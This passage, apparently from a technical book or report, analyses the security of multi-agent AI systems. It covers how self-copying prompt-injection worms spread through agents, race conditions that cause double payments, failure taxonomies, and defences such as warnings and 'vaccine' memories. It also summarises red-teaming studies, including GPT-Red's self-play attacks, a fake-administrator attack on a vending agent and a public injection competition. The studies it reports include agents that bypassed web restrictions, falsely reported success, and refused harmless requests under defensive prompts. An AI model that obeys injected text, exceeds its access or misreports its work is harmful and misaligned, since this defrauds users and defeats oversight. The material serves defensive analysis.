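Epidemiologists use the same number, R, for diseases. If each infected agent contacts five others and has a 30% chance of infecting each one, R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. On average, the first agent infects 1.5 others, those infect 2.25, and the tenth round brings about 58 new infections if there are enough agents left to infect. By chance, the first agent infects nobody in 17% of cases (0.7⁵). Including those cases, about a third of outbreaks die out before they become large.

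With five contacts and a 10% chance, R is 0.5 and each round is half the size of the last. The average total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

Two infections can still cause harm. An attacker who wants the contents of one mailbox may need to infect only one agent, and OMNI-Leak steered three agents without any self-copying text.

Zhang and colleagues calculated this number for their five models, assuming each agent has five contacts. For the chance p, they used the share of trials in which every stage succeeded, including the attacker's task. But an agent can pass the worm on without running that task, so the share of trials in which it passed the worm on is a better measure of spread. The last column below uses that share.

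| Model | All stages succeeded | Passed the worm on | R from all stages | R from passing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 95% | 4.20 | 4.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 89% | 3.90 | 4.45 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 64% | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 63% | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 55% | 2.00 | 2.75 |

Even with the most resistant model, each infected agent would infect well over one other on average. The study measured the infection percentages but assumed that each agent contacts five others, and many OpenClaw agents may never meet another agent. With Kimi-K2.5, the worm would die out if each infected agent reached only one other.

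The spread also depends on how long an agent stays infected, because it can infect others in every cycle of interaction. Zhang and colleagues count new infections per cycle. Their basic assumption is that an infected agent's owner has a 5% chance of cleaning it in each cycle, so it stays infected for 20 cycles on average. At 0.5 new infections per cycle, it could infect ten others in that time if it kept meeting new agents. The example with a 10% chance of infection is therefore safe only if those five contacts are all that the agent has before somebody cleans it.

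The study projects that, with cleaning at that rate, the share of infected agents in a network of 40,000 would level off at 95 to 97%. If owners cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, it would level off at 37 to 58%. These projections also assume that any agent can meet any other and that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before. Real agents cluster in separate companies and chat groups, so a worm could run out of new contacts long before it reached most agents.

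### Agents that run the same model

The calculation above assumes that each agent responds independently. That is a poor assumption for agents that run the same model with similar instructions, because a text that persuades one will probably persuade the rest.

Suppose that agents obey 10% of hostile texts on average. If they respond independently, every text has a 10% chance with every agent. If they are identical, one text in ten works on all of them and the other nine work on none. A test that measured only the average would give the same result for both groups, but a worm would spread very differently. With five new contacts for each infected agent, these are the average numbers of new infections:

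| Round | Independent agents | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 12.5 |

For the identical agents, these averages combine nine texts that never spread with one that infects 125 agents in the third round. An attacker who can use the same model can also try texts on it privately and release only one that works, instead of choosing one at random. This would take ten tries on average and would raise R from 0.5 to 5.

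Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have different roles and histories and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The repeated attempts in *AgentWorm* suggest roughly where. On the first attempt, the worm completed every stage against GLM-5 in 48% of trials, so it must have entered the instruction file at least that often. If the three attempts had been independent, at most 14% of the files would have stayed clean (0.52³), but 36% did. Much of the result depended on the route of attack, because the worm succeeded against GLM-5 in 90% of trials as a skill but in only 39% by each of the other routes. Every copy of GLM-5 in a network would share these strengths and weaknesses.

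Chance played a larger part in whether attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded. The attacker's success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after three, not far from the 90% expected if the attempts were independent.

A company could run different models in different agents, so that the same self-copying instruction is less likely to work on all of them. This helps only where the models have different weaknesses. Four of the five models in *AgentWorm* were infected through skills in 87 to 91% of trials, so mixing those four would have given little protection against attacks spread through skills.

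### What write access, contacts and copying do to the number

Each defence acts on a different part of R. Let o be the chance that a recipient reads and obeys the text, c the chance that it then produces a working copy, and w the share of agents that can write anywhere other agents will read. Then

R = w × k × o × c

If all agents can write, each has five contacts, and the chances of obeying and copying are 50% and 60%, then R is 1 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. Halving any one factor halves R, and halving two divides it by four.

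#### Write access

An agent that can't write to anything other agents read may become infected, but it can't pass the worm on. In the example, R falls below 1 if fewer than two-thirds of the agents can write. This assumes the company removes write access at random. If it restricts ten tool agents that rarely post but leaves write access for the one that posts to every channel, R may hardly change.

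The restriction also has to cover the channel that the worm uses. Zhang and colleagues tested four of the models with OpenClaw's limits on shell commands switched on. The attacker's tasks never ran, so the measured attack success rate was zero. But agents could still edit their instruction files and post messages, and the share that passed the worm on fell only from 76% to 70%. With five contacts, R would still be 3.5. A company that monitored only for harmful commands could miss an infection that had reached every agent in its network.

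In these tests, OpenClaw's sandbox stopped every agent from keeping the worm or passing it on. The sandbox runs tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the instruction file when the session ends, so legitimate changes are lost too. Such a sandbox would probably do less against a worm like Morris II, which spreads through the assistant's replies and does not need to change the assistant's instructions.

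The researchers found 50 OpenClaw configurations on GitHub that people had apparently used, and none had the sandbox or the command limits switched on. People who publish their configurations may be less careful than others, but the finding is still a strong argument for turning the sandbox on by default.

#### Contacts

Reducing contacts from five to three lowers R in the example from 1.5 to 0.9. In general, to keep R below 1, k has to be less than 1 divided by the chance that each contact passes the worm on. At the 63% success rate in *AgentWorm*, that allows only one contact. Similarly, in the study's own projection, when owners cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, the worm died out with one contact per cycle but persisted with two.

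In a system with a planner, the average number of contacts per agent can understate how fast a worm can spread. If a planner exchanges messages with ten tool agents that never contact one another, the average agent has fewer than two contacts. But a worm that infects the planner can reach all ten in the next step. Limiting what the planner passes on will therefore reduce the spread more than limiting any one tool agent.

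Shared state can also increase contacts without anyone noticing. When an agent writes an entry to a team's long-term memory, every agent that later reads the entry becomes a contact, including agents the team hasn't yet created. Removing the entry promptly reduces the number of contacts.

#### Copying

If a filter removes a fraction f of the copies, R becomes R × (1 − f), and the worm dies out when f is greater than 1 − 1/R. The filter has to catch more than a third of the copies when R is 1.5, and about 79% for Minimax-M2.5, which has an R of 4.75. The same formula gives the share of a population that needs a fully effective vaccine to stop a disease from spreading, and some researchers have tried a form of vaccination on agents.

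A filter that looks for exact copies would miss text that a model has reworded. Fixed fields like those in the invoice records are more reliable because they can't carry a paragraph of instructions. But they would not stop the invoice fraud, and a field that accepts links or free-text notes would let a worm through.

Documents and emails need free text, but software can remove hidden text and quoted messages before an agent reads them. Gridinsoft recommends checking documents Copilot produced before using them as sources. A person who reviews only the visible page would miss Måløy's white text, so the check has to include everything Copilot would read.

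#### Obedience

Written warnings make agents less likely to obey a malicious instruction, but in *AgentWorm* they did not help enough to stop the spread. The strictest rules, which told agents never to edit their own instructions in response to a message, web page or skill, cut the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts, R is still 1.85, even on the study's own narrower measure.

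Lowering obedience is also the defence that identical agents weaken most. Once an attacker finds a text that works on the model, o is close to 1 for every agent running that model, whatever the average was in testing. In the example, R then rises from 1.5 to 3. A cautious designer would therefore assume that o is 1 and choose the other limits to keep R below 1. With five contacts, ordinary software or a human reviewer then has to stop more than 80% of the working copies of the text.

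## Coordination failures that need no attacker

The attacks described so far all begin with text meant to mislead an agent. Agents can also cause harm when everything they read was true and each does its job properly, because they read and write shared state at different times.

### Two timelines

Suppose the office assistant gains a second payment agent to clear long lists faster. Both agents search the ledger for unpaid invoices and find the printing company's £480 invoice.

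| Time | Payment agent A | Payment agent B | Ledger row | Total paid to printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Reads the row | | Unpaid | £0 |
| 09:00:05 | Plans the payment | Reads the row | Unpaid | £0 |
| 09:00:30 | Pays £480 | Plans the payment | Unpaid | £480 |
| 09:00:31 | Records confirmation 7001 | Plans the payment | Paid, 7001 | £480 |
| 09:00:40 | | Pays £480 | Paid, 7001 | £960 |
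| 09:00:41 | | Records confirmation 7002 | Paid, 7002 | £960 |

Agent B acted on a stale read, a value that was correct when B read it but had changed by the time B used it. B therefore made the second payment, a duplicate action. The last line of the table also shows a lost update, in which one write erases another. B's confirmation number replaced A's, so the ledger shows only one payment while the bank statement shows two.

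A planner can also act on data that has changed since it was read. In this example, the planner checks that the account can cover both invoices, £1,630 in total, just before the rent leaves the account, and then relies on the old balance.

| Time | Event | Balance at the bank | Balance the planner is using |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Planner reads the balance | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 09:00:20 | Landlord collects £900 by direct debit | £1,100 | £2,000 |
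| 09:00:45 | Planner orders both payments | £1,100 | £2,000 |
| 09:00:50 | Payment agent pays the printer £480 | £620 | £2,000 |
| 09:00:52 | Payment agent pays the caterer £1,150 | −£530 | £2,000 |

Ordinary programs can make both mistakes, but a simple database operation finishes so quickly that other programs have little time to interfere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model can spend seconds or minutes reasoning between reading a value and acting on it. The old value also stays in the model's context, and the model will keep using it unless something prompts it to read the value again.

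*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a live test cluster, a group of machines running several services. Agent A had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services for the next release. Before the copy existed, A listed the services that needed repair. At 4.5 seconds B looked up the service's current version, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it made the copy. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the services on its list, but the faulty copy remained, ready to receive live traffic at the next release. Both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Giving each agent its own files to change, as developers often do, would not have prevented the failure, because the two agents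 never wrote to the same object.

### Four repairs and their costs

#### Version checks

A version check gives each ledger row a number that rises with every change. To write to a row, an agent must supply the number it read, and the ledger rejects the write if the number has changed since. This prevents the double payment only if the agents write before they pay. Agent A would change the row from "unpaid" to "being paid by A", and B's attempt to claim the row would then fail. In the timeline the agents pay first, so B would discover the conflict only after paying.

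An agent whose write fails may have to discard minutes of reasoning and start again. Lyu and colleagues measured this wasted work on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same state. With version checks and full restarts, there was about one restart per trial. The agents took longer than if they had worked one at a time, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

Version checks do better when software can easily detect conflicts at the end. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a coding system in which each agent works on its own copy of the repository and software checks the changes when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3%, while a single agent scored 57.2% and agents sharing one workspace scored slightly lower, at 55.5%.

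#### Locks

A lock makes the second agent wait. Agent A locks the row before reading it and unlocks it after recording the payment, so B can't read the row until it is marked "paid". Meanwhile, every other agent that needs the row waits for A's model to finish reasoning. Two agents can also deadlock, blocking each other indefinitely, if each holds a lock that the other needs. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per trial, and the agents finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one at a time. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

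Much of this overhead comes from protecting the data the whole time the model is reasoning, which a payment doesn't require. Once an agent has decided to pay, ordinary software can lock the row, confirm it is still unpaid, mark it as being paid and unlock it within milliseconds. The trial copy is harder to protect, because B's work depended on a version number B had read earlier.

Locks and version checks on the ledger wouldn't prevent the overdraft, because the landlord's direct debit doesn't go through the ledger. The bank has to prevent it, for instance by refusing any payment that would take the account below zero.

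#### Request identifiers

A request identifier lets the bank refuse any repeat, just as the single-use token prevented a second payment after a crash. When two agents may pay the same invoice, the identifier has to be derived from the invoice. If each agent generates its own random number, the bank treats the requests as separate and pays both. Ordinary software should build the identifier, since a model might write "INV-204" one time and "Invoice 204" the next.

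A repeated payment request creates a second payment unless it carries the same identifier as the first and the bank supports and stores identifiers. If a supplier is owed two instalments on one invoice, each instalment needs its own identifier, or the supplier will receive only the first. Some actions, such as setting a supplier's address, don't need this protection because repeating them leaves the same result.

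#### Letting the agent repair its own plan

*CoAgent* notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent's model decides which steps to redo. If a write happens in the wrong order, software reverses it with an undo operation that the tool registered in advance. Compared with running the agents one at a time, this method was 1.4 times as fast, used 15% more tokens and came within 5% of the same correctness. It is less suitable for payments, because undoing one depends on the recipient returning the money. It also relies on a model to judge whether a change matters, and an inexpensive model got this wrong in 5% of trials even though nobody was trying to mislead it.

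Developers mostly have to add such protections themselves. According to *S-Bus* (2026), which proposes a coordination layer for shared state, the frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't control which agent may write to a given item, and conflicts are noticed only afterwards, if at all.

### Why teams of agents failed in 2025

Timing explains only some of the ways honest agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 200 traces of what agents wrote and did in seven open-source systems, including Magentic-One, while working on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Six of these systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks on the benchmarks the paper reports.

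To build the list of failure types, annotators read more than 150 traces, noted what had gone wrong and grouped their notes. Three annotators then labelled five traces independently. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they revised the definitions, agreement rose to 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77, but the researchers seem to have checked this on only the last five traces.

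The April 2025 version of the study gives these frequencies for its 14 types of failure:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating a finished step (17.1%), not following the task's requirements (11.0%), not recognising that the task is complete (9.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), guessing instead of asking (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
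| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), missing or incomplete checks (6.8%), incorrect checks (6.7%) |

The most common type of failure, repeating a finished step, does little harm when the step is a search. When the step is a payment, an agent can pay the printer twice even if no other agent uses the ledger. A request identifier would also prevent the second payment.

In one trace, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read documentation saying the username was a phone number, but it didn't pass this on, and the supervisor didn't ask. They repeated the wrong login until the task failed. Checking agents also often missed errors. One approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves, because the agent had checked things like whether the code compiled but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

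Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles of a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6. The paper gives ChatDev's original success rate as 33% in one place and implies 25% in another, so ChatDev still failed at least half of its tasks with the better fix. The researchers expect that better models alone won't solve these problems. Their experiment kept the model the same, so it shows that design matters but not how much a better model would help.

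### What the 2026 studies changed

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), a group that includes six of the same researchers, have since argued in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that a fixed list of failures can't cover every system. They describe software that writes a separate list for each system from that system's traces. Lists for six subject areas had an average pairwise overlap of just 14%. A coding agent solved 70% of problems when it reviewed its work against the list written for it, 68% when it used the original 14 types, and 60% with free-form self-criticism, so the fixed list provided most of the benefit in that test.

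*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and could reach the others only through messages. This setup is closer to two companies' assistants dealing with each other than to one planner with its tool agents. The study identifies 20 types of failure but makes no claims about how their rates compare across models, so it can't show whether agents have become more reliable since 2025.

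Several of these failures could occur in the invoice run. Lead agents routinely submitted their work before the agents they had consulted replied, and they did so more often in larger teams. Some agents acted on expired approvals. The researchers also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against its source, though in some scenarios this is less surprising because only the other agent could reach the source. By contrast, the agent in *ClawSafety* checked an email against other sources.

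Both the 2025 study and this one relied partly on AI to label traces. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), another taxonomy, warns against treating such labels as definitive explanations, because several causes can interact in one failure.

### One faulty agent in three arrangements

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage one unreliable agent does to a team. The researchers made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

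Performance fell by an average of 23.7% where agents passed work along a line, 10.5% where they all talked to one another as equals, and 5.5% where one agent sat above the others. Huang and colleagues attribute the top agent's advantage to receiving several answers to the same question, for example from two debaters. The planner in the invoice assistant may not share this advantage, because it receives only one answer from one retrieval agent and has nothing to compare it with.

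The mix of tasks may also explain part of the gap. A faulty agent caused the largest drop in programming, at 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. One of the two line systems and one of the two systems of equals did only programming, while both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task.

The researchers also tried telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to correct them. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in two of the more vulnerable systems. An inspector can often find a bug by reading the code, but it could not tell from reading the caterer's new account number that the account belongs to somebody else.

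### When a reliability failure becomes a security problem

#### An attacker can provoke it

An accidental double payment is a bookkeeping problem, but it becomes a security problem if someone can cause it deliberately. A dishonest supplier could submit the same invoice through two channels at once, hoping that a different agent will handle each copy. A long attachment might make a double payment more likely by delaying one agent between reading the ledger and paying. An injection filter would not catch this, because neither message needs to contain an instruction.

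Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues tested an attacker who does this, so the success rate against real agents is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues list related tactics, again as possibilities rather than observed attacks. An attacker could time a dangerous request for a busy period, when tired reviewers approve everything. If a system approves requests automatically after two hours, the attacker could submit one on a Friday evening.

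#### It can hide an attack

Frequent mistakes also make attacks harder to notice. In one run in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent working on an antitrust case stated that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. The researchers note that an outside observer can't distinguish this kind of error from deliberate deception without logs from the agents' own environments. A company that sees such errors every week may well ignore one that an attacker caused.

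Lost updates can destroy evidence of an attack. If an attacker had steered payment agent A into paying a different account, B's legitimate payment would have overwritten the fraudulent payment's confirmation number, and the ledger would look normal. An append-only log kept by ordinary software would preserve both numbers.

#### It can lead an agent to widen its own access

Agents sometimes work around obstacles. When Shekkizhar and colleagues gave agents goals that they couldn't achieve with the access they had, some bypassed the researchers' web restrictions by going through the model provider's service. Teams that did this could still pass the task's test, so a developer who looked only at the score would have seen a success.

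A stale read could start the same behaviour in the invoice assistant. If a payment fails because the balance has changed, the payment agent might look for another account to pay from. An attacker who later steers the agent can use any access it gained this way. Searching for a solution also exposes an agent to more untrusted text, as when the agents in the 2025 hijacking experiments found a hostile file unprompted.

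### Ordinary bugs and failures of interpretation

The failures in the two timelines are ordinary distributed-systems bugs. Two programs without any language model would also pay the printer twice if they read and wrote in the same order, and researchers described both locks and version checks decades ago.

Yang and colleagues reply that developers can't simply reuse the old techniques, because agents behave unpredictably and their reasoning takes far more resources than a database operation. Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support this for long tasks. But the bug isn't new just because repairing it takes more resources, and the old repair works well for a payment, where the lock can last milliseconds.

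Yang and colleagues also overstate how many failures are of this kind. Cemri and colleagues labelled 36.9% of failures as misalignment between agents, and Yang and colleagues attribute these to stale reads and inconsistent state. Stale reads could have caused some of them, but none of the six types in the group is defined by stale reads. The two most common types, acting against one's own reasoning and guessing instead of asking, can occur when no other agent is changing anything.

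Many of the other failures come from agents interpreting natural language, and a version number can't detect them. When a user asked ChatDev for a word game with a new word each day, it wrote one with a small fixed list of words, and did so again after the user explicitly ruled that out. In the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents dropped or altered price limits and approval requirements when they delegated work. A sub-agent can also return data for the wrong period without any warning.

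The failure on the test cluster combined both kinds. The timing of the two agents' work created the faulty copy, and agent A's narrow reading of its instructions left it in place. When A listed the services again in its final check, the faulty copy was on the list, but A decided that it was outside the incident it had been asked to fix.

The printer could also receive a double payment that no lock would prevent. Suppose it sends an invoice on Monday and a reminder on Thursday that gives the amount but not the invoice number. The retrieval agent records the reminder as a second invoice. A single payment agent then pays both, one after the other, using an up-to-date ledger and a different identifier for each. Ordinary software could hold any payment with the same supplier and amount as a recent one until a person checks it, although this would also delay payment for some genuine repeat orders.

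## Teaching agents to distrust one another

Many of the failures described so far happened because one agent trusted another. Developers can make agents harder to fool, either by changing what a model reads before it starts work or by training it on attacks. Neither method requires redesigning the system, but a more suspicious agent may also refuse legitimate requests from other agents.

### A laboratory with one compromised agent

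*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemical research laboratory run by seven agents. Atlas, the project manager, assigns work to specialists such as a literature reviewer and a data analyst. Deng, the robot technician, writes the code that operates a laboratory robot.

Each run began with a genuine research task for Atlas. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of them a hostile instruction, designed to make the robot run a reaction that would cause an explosion. They chose the agent at random but excluded Atlas, who has authority over the others, and Deng, who would probably have obeyed without telling anyone. The attack therefore usually had to spread before it could do harm. The agents reworded the instruction as they passed it on.

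The researchers compared four defences, each applied to every agent:

- **Passive instructions** are a few sentences in the system prompt that tell the agent to watch for attempts to subvert it.
- **Active instructions** also tell the agent to warn its colleagues.
- **Passive vaccines** are false memories, placed at the start of the agent's history, of receiving a harmful order and ignoring it. In one, somebody orders the agent to flood the laboratory.
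- **Active vaccines** are false memories in which the agent also warns a colleague.

None of the instructions or memories mentioned the reaction used in the test. For each model and defence, the researchers ran 36 simulations. The first figure in the table is what they call robustness, the percentage of simulations that ended without an explosion. The second is acceptance, the percentage of the time that agents accepted six unusual but harmless requests in a separate experiment.

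| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccines | Active vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1 / 91.7 | 72.2 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 97.2 | 80.6 / 95.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 / 64.4 | 100 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.8 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 91.7 / 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6 / 97.8 | 94.4 / 68.3 | 91.7 / 74.4 | 77.8 / 96.7 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6 / 91.7 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 94.4 / 92.2 |
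| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 / 92.2 | 69.4 / 63.9 | 80.6 / 77.8 | 50.0 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 90.6 |
| Average of these five | 76.7 / 87.6 | 87.2 / 53.5 | 87.8 / 59.9 | 83.3 / 88.1 | 90.0 / 87.7 |

(The paper's own averages for acceptance differ by up to about a point, apparently because they include a sixth model that its table leaves out.)

Without a defence, 42 of the 180 runs ended in an explosion. Active vaccines reduced that to 18 and active instructions to 22, but the difference between the two defences is small enough to be chance. Vaccines have a clearer advantage in the acceptance of harmless requests, which they left almost unchanged, while both kinds of instruction cut it by about a third. In the most extreme case, the August version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion, but the agents accepted only one harmless request in six.

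No defence worked for every model. Passive vaccines did not help GPT-4o mini, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had more explosions with either kind of instruction than with none.

### Why suspicion costs cooperation

An agent that has only the text of a message must decide how odd a request can be before it refuses. A false claim can look exactly like a true one, as with the caterer's change of bank, so a general warning makes the agent refuse more often without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

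How much a refusal matters depends on the work. Suppose that agents running the August version of GPT-4o receive 1,000 unusual but legitimate requests for every attack. Judging by the table, passive instructions would make them refuse about 656 more of those requests and would remove a 19% chance that the attack succeeds. That might be acceptable in a laboratory where an attack could cause an explosion, but few offices would accept it to prevent one bad payment.

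Vaccines seem to avoid this trade-off, but the test may have overstated how well they work. In the examples that Peigné and colleagues print, every hostile message in the false memories is marked urgent or critical. Ten of the 12 attack texts also claimed urgency, and none of the six harmless requests did. The vaccines may have taught agents only to distrust urgent messages, which would work in this experiment but wouldn't help against the caterer's calm email about a new bank.

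The same six requests may make the instructions seem to reduce cooperation more than they do. All six concerned toxic substances or radiation, and one asked for the lethal dose of pharmaceutical waste in drinking water. A newly cautious agent might refuse that request but still agree to reformat a spreadsheet.

The active defences may also create a weakness that the study did not test. They encourage agents to send warnings, and some of the attack texts were fake warnings that the laboratory had been taken over. An attacker who couldn't cause an explosion might still stop the work by making the agents raise alarms about one another.

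### How OpenAI trained an attacker

All of these models date from 2024. OpenAI has since taken a much more expensive approach with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that found the self-copying injections described earlier. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how it learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing. Each round of training has five steps:

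1. Software picks a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker can write, such as the body of an email or the result of a web search.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It can do this many times.
3. Automatic checks examine the final attack. If it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach, GPT-Red earns nothing.
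4. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. A varied group of defenders forced it to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Its first attacks were crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, but later ones imitated the defender's private reasoning, exploiting the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured with their probes.

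OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Such training has to balance suspicion against cooperation, because a defender that refuses everything can't complete the user's task. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests in tests that OpenAI designed. If so, training avoided most of the loss of cooperation that written instructions caused in the laboratory experiment.

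### What the 99.95% covers

According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

A direct injection is an attack in the user's own message that tries to override the developer's rules. The outsiders in the invoice fraud and OMNI-Leak used indirect injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times the direct rate. The indirect rate is more relevant to a planner and its tool agents.

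GPT-5.6 failed more often on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole categories of task out of the model's training. On these held-out tests, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the failures may reflect grading errors, but Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata to make the message look like it came from a trusted administrator. Ordinary software that checked who had sent the message could have stopped this without any change to the model.

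### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. The security company Gray Swan ran it in late 2025 with support from government institutes and several AI developers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

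Participants successfully attacked every model, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, which researchers had trained specifically to resist injection. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

The rates can overstate or understate the risk from real attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real outsider would rarely have, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any extra filters. On the other hand, the count of attempts includes exploratory ones that nobody submitted for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

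A low attack success rate also reflects the skill of the attackers. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the same scenarios. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants. The human results had made the same model look much safer.

Attacks that broke the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were especially likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues tried all 44 such attacks in their collection on the other models, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that mixes models from different developers therefore can't assume that the models' weaknesses are unrelated.

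Models have improved since then. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the competition, though replaying old attacks doesn't show what people would invent for a new model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. The organisers have kept setting new challenges, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

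### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes in n attempts is n × p. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for direct injections, 10,000 attempts give

10,000 × 0.0005 = 5

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

At the indirect rate of 3.77%, the expected number is 377, and the attacker has an even chance of success after only 18 attempts.

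Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's failure rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The last column shows the rates that independent attempts would produce.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
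| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some targets are much harder than others, so an attacker soon breaks the weak ones and then keeps failing on the rest. The attacker therefore succeeds less often than the simple formula predicts, but persistence still raised the chance of success from about one in 20 to nearly two in three.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat describes tests in which all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

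The expected number of successes is five whether or not the attempts are independent, but independence affects how those successes are distributed. Suppose one text in 2,000 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks a text at random and sends it 10,000 times has a 0.05% chance of succeeding every time and will otherwise get nothing, so the average is still five. As with worms, an attacker who can test texts privately on the same model doesn't have to pick at random.

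### When a colleague is the attacker

In GPT-Red's training, the attacker is assumed to be able to write in one place that an agent will read. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) also tested attackers who control an agent's system prompt and so decide what it tries to do. Their benchmark has 300 attacks on teams of four agents, in fields such as finance and healthcare. They ran it on ten models, the newest from 2025.

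A Byzantine agent, named after a problem in distributed computing, sabotages the work with false or nonsensical output. Averaged over the ten models, this attack succeeded in 44% of cases in Magentic-One and 47% in each of two arrangements without a central planner. Colluding agents, which work together towards a harmful goal, succeeded in only 4% of cases in Magentic-One and in 3% and 13% in the other two.

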